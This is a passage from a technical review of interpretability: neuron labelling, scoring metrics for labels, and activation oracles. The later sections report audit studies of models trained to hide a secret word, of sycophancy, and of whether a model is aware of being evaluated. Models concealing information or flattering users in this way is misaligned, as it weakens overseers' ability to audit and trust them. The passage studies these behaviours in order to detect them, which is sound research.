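Cammarata, who first had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, now argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. The strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the early work. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

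This is hard to explain if the original neurons were illegible because the network had too few of them. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts. For instance, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, the small networks should have combined unrelated concepts instead.

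The essay also reinterprets the circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, which introduced many researchers to superposition. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

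The proposed explanation for apparently mixed neurons in language models is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of inputs looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the steps. Other neurons only appear mixed because they were labelled incorrectly. A Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things, but it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text, the same error as with the John neuron. Some of the older evidence that neurons are poor units of analysis may therefore reflect the limits of labels based only on inputs.

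Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. This estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job. The 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The image-model result is better supported, but it concerns a classifier. Language models have to store far more facts, so a shortage of neurons could matter more in them.

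Shone and Dunlap provide evidence from language models that goes beyond judging the inputs. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Each fact was spread over many neurons, as defenders of superposition would expect, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An accurate label for one of them could still cover only a small part of how the model recalls that fact.

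#### Labels written by agents

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire found support for labelling neurons from their strongest activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

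The team did not define a neuron's job by the topics of its activating passages. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the labels, which the team evaluated in several ways:

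| Test | What a model did with the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with random text for comparison | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predicted the neuron's activation token by token, to stand in for the real values after ablation | Recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Input synthesis | Wrote new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a body of 10 billion tokens |

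The simulation result is the most informative because it tests whether the predicted activations can replace the neuron's real ones inside the model, but it applies only to strong activations. Detection against random text is an easier test, since a label as broad as "American geography" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. Input synthesis shows that the label describes something that activates the neuron, but not that it describes everything that does.

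None of the three figures alone shows that neurons are better units than other directions. That requires running the same analysis on random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues did for image models. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons compute. These baselines matter especially here because a capable agent might find a plausible explanation for almost any direction.

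inneratom-ai objected to the sparsity figures. Goodfire had left one expert, which is active on every token, out of the ablation. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model. Nor do these results test whether the neurons have clear jobs, since a model could use a great many neurons that are each easy to label. A labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% claim was still to come in late November 2026.

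In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons can be labelled directly, but a direction in the residual stream may still need an SAE or another method to separate its contents.

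#### Parameter components

One of her reasons comes from a different choice of unit, parameter components. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, whose team included Linsefors, object both to neurons and to SAE features. Neurons and heads don't always correspond to single computations. SAE features describe the activations passing through a network, and it is hard to relate them to the weights that do the computing. The team therefore splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces,

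W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

where each piece c responds to one direction in its input, V_c, and writes one direction to its output, U_c. A label for such a piece therefore has the same two sides as a label for a neuron.

There are countless ways to split a matrix like this. The training procedure searches for one in which only a few pieces matter on any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the model's output much. An adversarial search picks the removals most likely to change the output. This is a stricter requirement than switching off all the unneeded parts together, as Wang and colleagues did in their main faithfulness test on the IOI circuit.

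The pieces were about as interpretable as the learned features the team compared them to. They also covered attention layers, where a single piece often spans several heads. Some pieces work together to detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". In the MLP layers, the method found fewer active pieces than there are neurons, which Linsefors takes as evidence against superposition there. If those layers represented more concepts than they have neurons, one would expect the method to find more pieces than neurons. The team demonstrated the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the Llama model that Choi and colleagues labelled, so both the method and Linsefors's inference have less support in large models.

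## Scoring a label

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of labels by hand, so researchers give each label to another language model, the scorer, which uses it to predict something about the unit. They then compare the prediction with what the unit does. The 0.61 that Choi and colleagues report for their labels and the 95% that Tigges and colleagues report for theirs come from different tests of this kind, so the two figures can't be compared.

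### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation. The scorer reads the label and a passage, then predicts the unit's activation on every token, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a_i and the simulated ones s_i:

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (s_i − s̄)² ),

where ā and s̄ are the averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

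Here is an invented example. A neuron is active on the word "bank" when it means a financial institution, and more weakly on other words about lending. Its label is "the word 'bank'". On one six-token passage the numbers are:

| Token | The | bank | raised | its | interest | rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

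The averages are 2 and 1. The products of the deviations add up to 36 and the squared deviations to 50 and 30, so r = 36/√(50 × 30) ≈ 0.93. The scorer missed "interest" entirely, but this lowered the label's score very little. A worse fault is that the label also covers river banks, which we can't detect from this passage.

Correlation measures how well the label predicts the activations, whether or not they matter to the target model. Bills and colleagues had a more demanding measure, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht give as

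1 − E[JSD(simulated, real)] / E[JSD(mean, real)].

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares the target model's normal predictions with its predictions when the neuron's activations are replaced by either the simulated values or the neuron's average. The score is 1 if the simulated values leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. This score takes a lot of compute, so the OpenAI team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

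A neuron may be active so rarely that a random sample of test passages contains no activity to predict. The team therefore used "top-and-random" scoring, in which half the passages are the ones that activate the neuron most and half are random.

Even so, the 2023 labels averaged only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Scores were lower in deeper layers and dropped sharply as the target model got larger. The low scores may have been due as much to the neurons as to the labels. When the team alternated between labelling a direction in layer 10 and adjusting the direction to fit its label, the average score reached 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons.

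### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation. Paulo and colleagues proposed asking easier questions. In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few whole passages and decides which of them activate the unit. Let y(c) be 1 if the unit is active anywhere in passage c and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ(c) be the scorer's answer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as the accuracy over a set C of passages that the explainer has not seen:

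DS = (1/|C|) · Σ_c 1{ŷ(c) = y(c)}.

Accuracy lumps together two kinds of error. Recall is the share of activating passages that the label picks out, and precision is the share of the passages it picks out that really are activating:

recall = TP / (TP + FN), precision = TP / (TP + FP),

where TP counts correct detections, FN missed passages and FP false alarms.

Suppose we run a detection test on the invented "bank" neuron with ten passages. The neuron is active on four, all about financial institutions. Of the other six, four mention river banks or snow banks and two mention no bank at all. We compare the first label with a second, narrower one.

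| Label (invented) | Passages picked out | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'bank'" | 4 active, 4 inactive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "'bank' in news about central banks" | 2 active, 0 inactive | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The broad label has higher recall but lower precision. Its poor precision shows up only because the test included river banks. If the six inactive passages had been random text, they would probably have contained no banks of any kind, and the broad label would have scored perfectly.

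EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, illustrates the problem with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. EleutherAI thinks simulation is biased towards recall, and therefore towards labels that are too broad.

Fuzzing applies the yes-or-no question to individual tokens. The researchers mark some tokens in each passage, sometimes the ones that activate the unit and sometimes others, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. A label can score well on fuzzing if it names the right kind of word, even if it misses the context. One feature in Gemma 2 9B was active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as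 the right kind of word, but only 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain such verbs.

### Input synthesis

In input synthesis, the scorer writes its own test passages from the label, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test. One early method, Summarize and Score (SASC), which Atkinson and Feucht describe, computes

(mean activation on written text − mean activation on unrelated text) / σ,

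where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's activations. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use a measure they call clarity:

clarity = | 2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1 |,

where a_c is the activation on a random written passage and a_n the activation on a random ordinary one. Clarity is 1 if the written passages always activate the unit more strongly and 0 if there is no difference.

Having a scorer write new text from a label can show that the label is too broad, even when it fits existing text. One of Puri and colleagues' features responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label fits the activating passages well because they all contain the word. A scorer given only the label writes about ordinary belts, which don't activate the feature.

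Input synthesis has the opposite weakness to simulation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out that generated text covers only part of what activates a unit, which favours labels that are too specific. The invented label about central banks would score very well, since every passage written from it would activate the neuron. The test would not show that the neuron also activates on high-street banks and mortgage lenders.

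### Intervention scoring

The tests so far, apart from the ablation score, concern when a unit is active. Intervention scoring tests a label for what the unit does. Paulo and colleagues have the target model continue a prompt x twice, once normally and once with the unit's activation changed. The scorer then judges how likely the label z is, given each continuation:

S = E_x [ log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text) ].

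A high score means the changed text makes the label easier to guess. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which would be easy to describe but not very informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities on average (the KL divergence).

Puri and colleagues' version, which they call faithfulness, multiplies the unit's activation by several factors and looks for the one that produces the most text about the labelled concept:

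faithfulness = max(R_max − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0),

where R_max is the largest share of continuations that express the concept and R_0 is the share with the unit switched off. On Gemma-2-2B, SAE features averaged about 0.16 and neurons about 0.01. Individual units may have little influence on the text, but the measure also gives no credit to a unit whose job is to suppress a concept.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, but there is no simple description of what activates it. Its detection score was only 0.6. Across their sample, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. An audit that discarded every label with a low detection score would lose some of these features.

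### Agreement and cost

Besides detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring, Paulo and colleagues introduced two methods that need less compute. Surprisal scoring measures how much the label helps a language model predict the words of a passage, compared with a fixed dummy label. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and each passage into vectors, then measures how similar they are. The final score for both is the AUROC, the chance that a random activating passage ranks above a random inactive one.

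They compared the methods on 800 labels for SAE features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the main scorer. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages. The table gives rank correlations and the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

| Method | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
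| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | about $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | – |

Fuzzing scores matched human judgments better than simulation scores did, and cost at most a fifth as much. Simulation costs more when the scorer has to predict one token at a time, as it must with many commercial models because they don't expose the probabilities that the faster method needs.

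Simulation and detection scores agree only weakly, partly because they measure different things. A label for a feature that was active on parts of web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is much easier than predicting which part of it activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

A score also depends on how the test is set up. On the same 50 features, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports average fuzzing scores of 0.858 with one scorer and 0.790 with another. The choice of passages can matter more. In one experiment, a scorer that read the labels got 0.476 on passages made by joining four snippets, each centred on the token that activated the feature most. It scored 0.146 lower on natural passages. A rule that ignored the labels and predicted activity at the four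 centres got 0.496 on the joined passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

Detection scores do at least depend on the label's content. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports an average of 0.803 with the right labels and 0.504, about chance, with labels shuffled between features. Paulo and colleagues got 0.51 with random labels.

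### High scores, false labels

Beating a random label is a low standard. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied a stricter one to 300 of the GPT-4 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They read each label as the claim that the neuron is active on everything the label describes and on nothing else.

To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003. Labels with higher simulation scores did not do better on these tests (the correlation was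 −0.1), but all 300 labels had high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

Huang and colleagues trace the gap to top-and-random scoring. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label reads "years 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. The simulation test used five top passages, which would all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score.

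Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as active, whereas the labels were meant to describe strong activations. This may explain some of the low recall, since weak activations on unrelated text count against a label. It can't explain the low precision, because more than a third of the strings that should have activated the neurons did not activate them even weakly.

Their second test was causal. A model given the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. They inserted a neuron's activation from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and checked whether the answer changed to 2001, as it should if the neuron encodes the year. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs on which the answer changes as predicted. Because one neuron can rarely change the answer alone, they also replaced the activations of larger groups, up to all the neurons in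 a layer, starting with those linked most confidently to the concept by their GPT-4 labels.

The groups chosen by label did about as well as random groups, except when the labels were about numbers. Groups chosen by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant tokens did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So some neurons did carry these concepts, but the labels mostly failed to identify them.

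Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes up this idea by describing features in a structured language with more definite meanings.

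### Broad labels for rare units

Oikarinen and colleagues asked whether the formulas can distinguish good labels from bad ones. They imagine a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" has perfect precision. Only a measure that combines recall and precision, such as intersection over union, IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN), ranks "pet" first. Its IoU is 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

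Two tests check whether a measure gives a lower score, as it should, when a concept is too narrow or too broad. The missing labels test narrows the correct concept by randomly removing half of the inputs that count as examples of it. The extra labels test broadens the concept by adding random inputs until there are twice as many examples. Of the 18 measures tested, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

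Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual measures for detection and fuzzing, all failed the extra labels test because most units are rarely active. If a unit is active on one input in 1,000 and its label covers that input and one other, half of the inputs it covers are wrong, so its precision is 0.5. But the label gives only one false alarm among the 999 inactive inputs, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive inputs, is 0.9995.

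Correlation passed both tests when the inputs were a uniform sample, but failed the extra labels test with top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones on units whose function was already known. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

Puri and colleagues found the same weakness in labels already in use, which Choi and colleagues had produced for Llama neurons with an explainer trained to achieve high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and on responsiveness, which measures whether natural passages that fit the label activate the unit more strongly. They were worse on purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only on such passages. An explainer trained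 to do well on one score may therefore get worse in ways that the score doesn't measure.

Uniform sampling would avoid the bias, but it is often impractical. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample would probably contain neither, so it couldn't test the label. *Beyond Top Activations*, a follow-up from Oikarinen's group designed for human raters, uses a model to choose the most informative inputs. This is a form of importance sampling, which picks some inputs more often and gives them less weight to compensate.

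Another remedy is to make the inactive passages harder to tell from the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 passages per feature on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. It also has two models from different companies write labels and score each other's. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes discrimination scoring, in which the scorer has to use a label to tell the feature's passages from those of the most similar features. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish between similar features.

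The same paper offers another correction that needs no new test. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, so a score of 0.9 would become 0.3 if three features shared it. This seems too crude, because an SAE may contain three features for the same thing, and then all three labels would be correct.

Averaging over features can also mislead. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's share of the total activation on each input. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the total. The features with the largest shares were harder to interpret than the rest, so an average that counts every feature equally overstates how much of the model's activity the labels explain.

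### Good scores from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues found that their automatic labels often scored about as well on random Pythia models as on trained ones. They made the random models by using the weights from before training, by replacing every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, or by replacing every matrix except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

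In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing AUROCs for the random and trained versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap was wider in small models. An earlier Anthropic study found a clear difference between trained and random models, but it used a model with only one layer.

The likely reason is that a random network's activations still preserve which word is in the input. An SAE can then find a feature that is active on one word, and an explainer can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues support this with a measure of how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

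So the result doesn't show that the labels are wrong, and Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs for trained models find nothing of interest.

The comparison also depends on what the researchers randomise. Paulo and colleagues used an untrained SAE on a trained model as their baseline, and its median fuzzing score was 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained SAE. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built stronger baselines by training SAEs with either the feature directions or the activation patterns constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They also came within 0.03 of fully trained SAEs on probing and matched them on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), so adding an intervention to the evaluation does not necessarily solve the problem.

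Some newer measures do better on this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts that people annotated in two image collections. Scores based on these matches dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and another measure, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero. CKNNA, one of the alternatives, rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones. However, the successful measures need annotated concepts, so they can't score a label for a concept that nobody annotated.

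## Training a model to answer questions about activations

A label describes what a unit does across many inputs. Researchers often have a narrower question, such as whether one activation shows that the model has detected a repeated name. Using a probe requires training a classifier for that specific question, and the logit lens outputs only single tokens. Since 2024, researchers have also tried putting the activation into a language model's prompt and asking about it in words.

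### From patching to question answering

The earliest methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), work much like activation patching, except that the second run uses a prompt designed to elicit a description of the saved activation. For instance, a researcher could save the activation at the second "John" in the sentence about the store, then run the same model on "Explain what this means: ?", replacing the model's activation at the question mark with the saved one. The remaining layers process it like any other part of the prompt, and the model generates an answer.

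Neither method trains the model for this, so it may process a vector from the middle layers poorly in such an unusual place. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared these methods with two that use training. They ran texts of up to 64 tokens through a target model and saved the activation at the last token. For each text, they asked one question about the gist and one about a detail, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

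| Method | Trained for the task | Score on Llama-3.1-8B | Score on Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | No | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| SelfIE | No | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| LatentQA | Yes | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt added this training in 2024 with LatentQA. They generated conversations in which the assistant follows a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. They then saved activations from part of each conversation and fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

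Training clearly makes a large difference. But Zhao and colleagues' test measures only how much of a text a method can recover from an activation, and someone who has the activation usually has the text too.

### Inside an activation oracle

At first, researchers trained each such model to answer one kind of question, such as questions about system prompts or SAE features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues designed the activation oracle to answer any question about an activation.

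Suppose someone saves three activations from layer 18 while the target model reads a film review, and wants to know whether the review is positive. The prompt for the oracle is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the software then changes the oracle's own vector h to

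h' = h + |h| · v / |v|,

where v is the saved activation and |·| is the length of a vector. The remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes its answer.

As an invented example with two-number vectors, suppose h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20). Then |h| = 5 and v/|v| = (0, 1), so h' = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). If v were (0, 2000), h' would be the same. This rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, whose lengths can differ a lot, as well as the difference between two activations. The drawback is that the oracle receives only the direction of v, not its length.

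LatentQA replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the oracle's own vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training. Adding a vector of matching length fixed this.

The oracle is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen original ones. Switching the adapter off turns the oracle back into the target, so the team could generate activations during training without storing them.

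### A million training examples

The training examples are of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before this? | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Pan and colleagues' conversations |

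Someone has to write or label every example of the last two kinds, but predicting nearby text needs no labels because the text already contains the answer. If a passage reads "The ferry leaves Dover at noon", the software can save the activation at "Dover" and ask the oracle for the next two tokens, which are "at noon". Each document yields many such questions, so the supply is practically unlimited. Karvonen and colleagues used web pages and chat logs, and asked for earlier tokens in half the examples and later tokens in the rest. The oracle never has to predict a token whose activation it has received, so it must use the information the activation contains about the surrounding text.

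The same task also teaches text inversion. An oracle that can rebuild a sentence from an activation can answer many questions from that sentence alone, without learning anything else about the target model. To limit this, the team supplied a single activation in two thirds of the classification examples, because activations from a whole sentence would make the task easier to solve by text inversion. They also varied the position of that activation, because the oracle generalised poorly when the position was always the same.

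Karvonen and colleagues tried using labels for SAE features as a fourth source. They kept about 45,000 labels with detection scores above 80%, which cost roughly $1,000 to produce, and turned them into questions such as "Is this feature related to sports?" The results were mixed, so they left this data out.

### Variety and quantity

The team compared an untrained model with three oracles to find out what each kind of training data contributes. The first oracle was trained only on system prompts, the second on system prompts and classification, and the third on the full mixture. The third did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two. But each broader set of training data also contained more examples, so the improvement could have come from quantity alone.

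They therefore ran a more controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B. One oracle received 400,000 examples about system prompts and classification, and another received the same number, but 60% were about predicting nearby text. The more varied mixture did better on most tests, although it contained far fewer question-and-answer examples. Using the full million examples improved results further. Variety and quantity both seem to help, at least for this model. But the comparison added only one new task, so we can't tell whether variety itself helped or whether predicting nearby text is just unusually good training.

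Training on varied data also made the results less dependent on the training settings. On a test about the user's gender, a Gemma oracle trained only on system prompts scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. Oracles trained on the full mixture gave similar results with most learning rates.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on seven classification datasets held out of training. The tasks included identifying the language of a sentence, the topic of a news story and whether a headline was about Barack Obama. For each question, the oracle received one activation from near the end of the text. The trained oracles did well, while untrained models were close to chance, possibly because they are sensitive to how the question is formatted. The oracles also worked on activations from one third and two thirds of the way through the target model, although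 they had trained only on layers one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through. They did much worse on very early layers.

This generalisation is useful but fairly modest. The oracles' training had already included yes-or-no questions about short texts, some of them about people's gender, which is also the subject of one of the seven new datasets. And once an oracle has recovered the word "Obama" from an activation, it can classify the headline from that word alone.

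### Vague and invented answers

The most thorough independent test so far had less encouraging results. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied the released oracle for Qwen3-32B to the model's ordinary reasoning, without first training a secret or a bad habit into the model. They judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers too vague or generic to be informative. For example, the oracle often reported that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which would fit almost any maths problem.

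The oracle often confabulated when it gave more specific answers. While the target model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. When the target model was about to give the result of an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting 10 or 12, even when the result was −8369. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the right number may have been among the oracle's other likely answers, which they didn't check.

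A leading question can also bias the oracle's answer. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target model problems with or without essential information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They gave the oracle the model's activations from neutral phrases like "That means we only need to" and asked whether the model was missing anything. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of cases where nothing was missing. When they inserted the same phrases into the model's work on the incomplete problems, the oracle reported missing information in 57% of cases, but never identified what was missing.

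In the secret-word game, Torrielli and colleagues found that almost none of the oracles' wrong free-text answers named any of the twenty possible words. The oracles wrote words like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question "What is the secret word in this text?" When the researchers scored the twenty candidates directly on these same samples, the right word scored highest in a third to a half of cases. The oracles had therefore extracted some information about the word, but gave a generic answer a higher probability than any particular word. An auditor needs a list of candidates to recover this information, and someone looking for an unknown problem won't have one.

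### Confidence and wording

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and an oracle will often answer with little basis. Asking for its confidence doesn't help. For example, the Gemma-2-9B oracle nearly always wrote "100".

Repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree works much better than relying on the oracle's reported confidence. Torrielli and colleagues give two examples in which the secret word was "blue" and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle answered once rightly and once wrongly. It reported 100% confidence both times, but 15 of twenty sampled answers matched the right answer and only 2 of twenty matched the wrong one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) kept only the items in the secret-word game where at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised an oracle's accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%,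 but left only 19.4% of the items. Agreement also doesn't rule out a systematic error, such as the repeated tens and twelves.

Results also depend on how researchers phrase and score the question. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. But its AUROC was 0.83, because it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when the model had been sycophantic. The order of the options can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", then asking again with the two words swapped to correct for position bias.

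Bauer and colleagues think Jakkli's team got near-chance results on sycophancy largely because the model tended to answer "No". That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Jakkli's team also reported AUROCs, which don't depend on a yes/no cutoff, and the best was about 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, although they tested it on its own training data. They had only ten transcripts with sycophancy and ten without, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

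The choice of activations can matter as much as the wording. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle trained only on system prompts got the secret word right 4.4% of the time when they supplied activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when they supplied a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn. On most other tests, the whole prompt worked better. Researchers who know the right answer can check which choice works better, but an auditor usually doesn't know the answer.

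### Persistent signals and blind spots

Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracle could detect a small vector for "pirate" added to the target model's activations, even though the vector was too weak to make any obvious difference to the model's replies. A language model that read the replies detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described thoughts about the sea. This may help explain why oracles do well on models with secrets trained into them. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow habit may add a similar, persistent direction to its activations, and that direction could be much easier to detect than a passing step in the model's reasoning.

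But an oracle can also learn to ignore such a signal. In most of these tests, researchers trained the oracle on activations of the original model and then used it on fine-tuned copies. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) instead trained oracles on the fine-tuned copies. They made versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words, and trained a separate oracle on each version. Training an oracle on a model that hid a word made the oracle worse at finding that word. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model found the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models that hid a different word and 35% for those trained on a model that hid the same word.

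A linear probe could still detect the word inside the oracle, even though the oracle didn't report it. One plausible reason is that a signal present in every training example doesn't help distinguish one example's right answer from another's, so training doesn't teach the oracle to report it. This would be a serious problem for an auditor who has no clean copy of the model to train on. It also means that an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

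Even a correct answer doesn't explain how the target model works. An oracle might report that John is the repeated name, but it wouldn't identify the heads that detected the repetition or show that the model uses the information. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling their approach "black-box interpretability". The oracle is also a second network whose reasoning nobody has explained.

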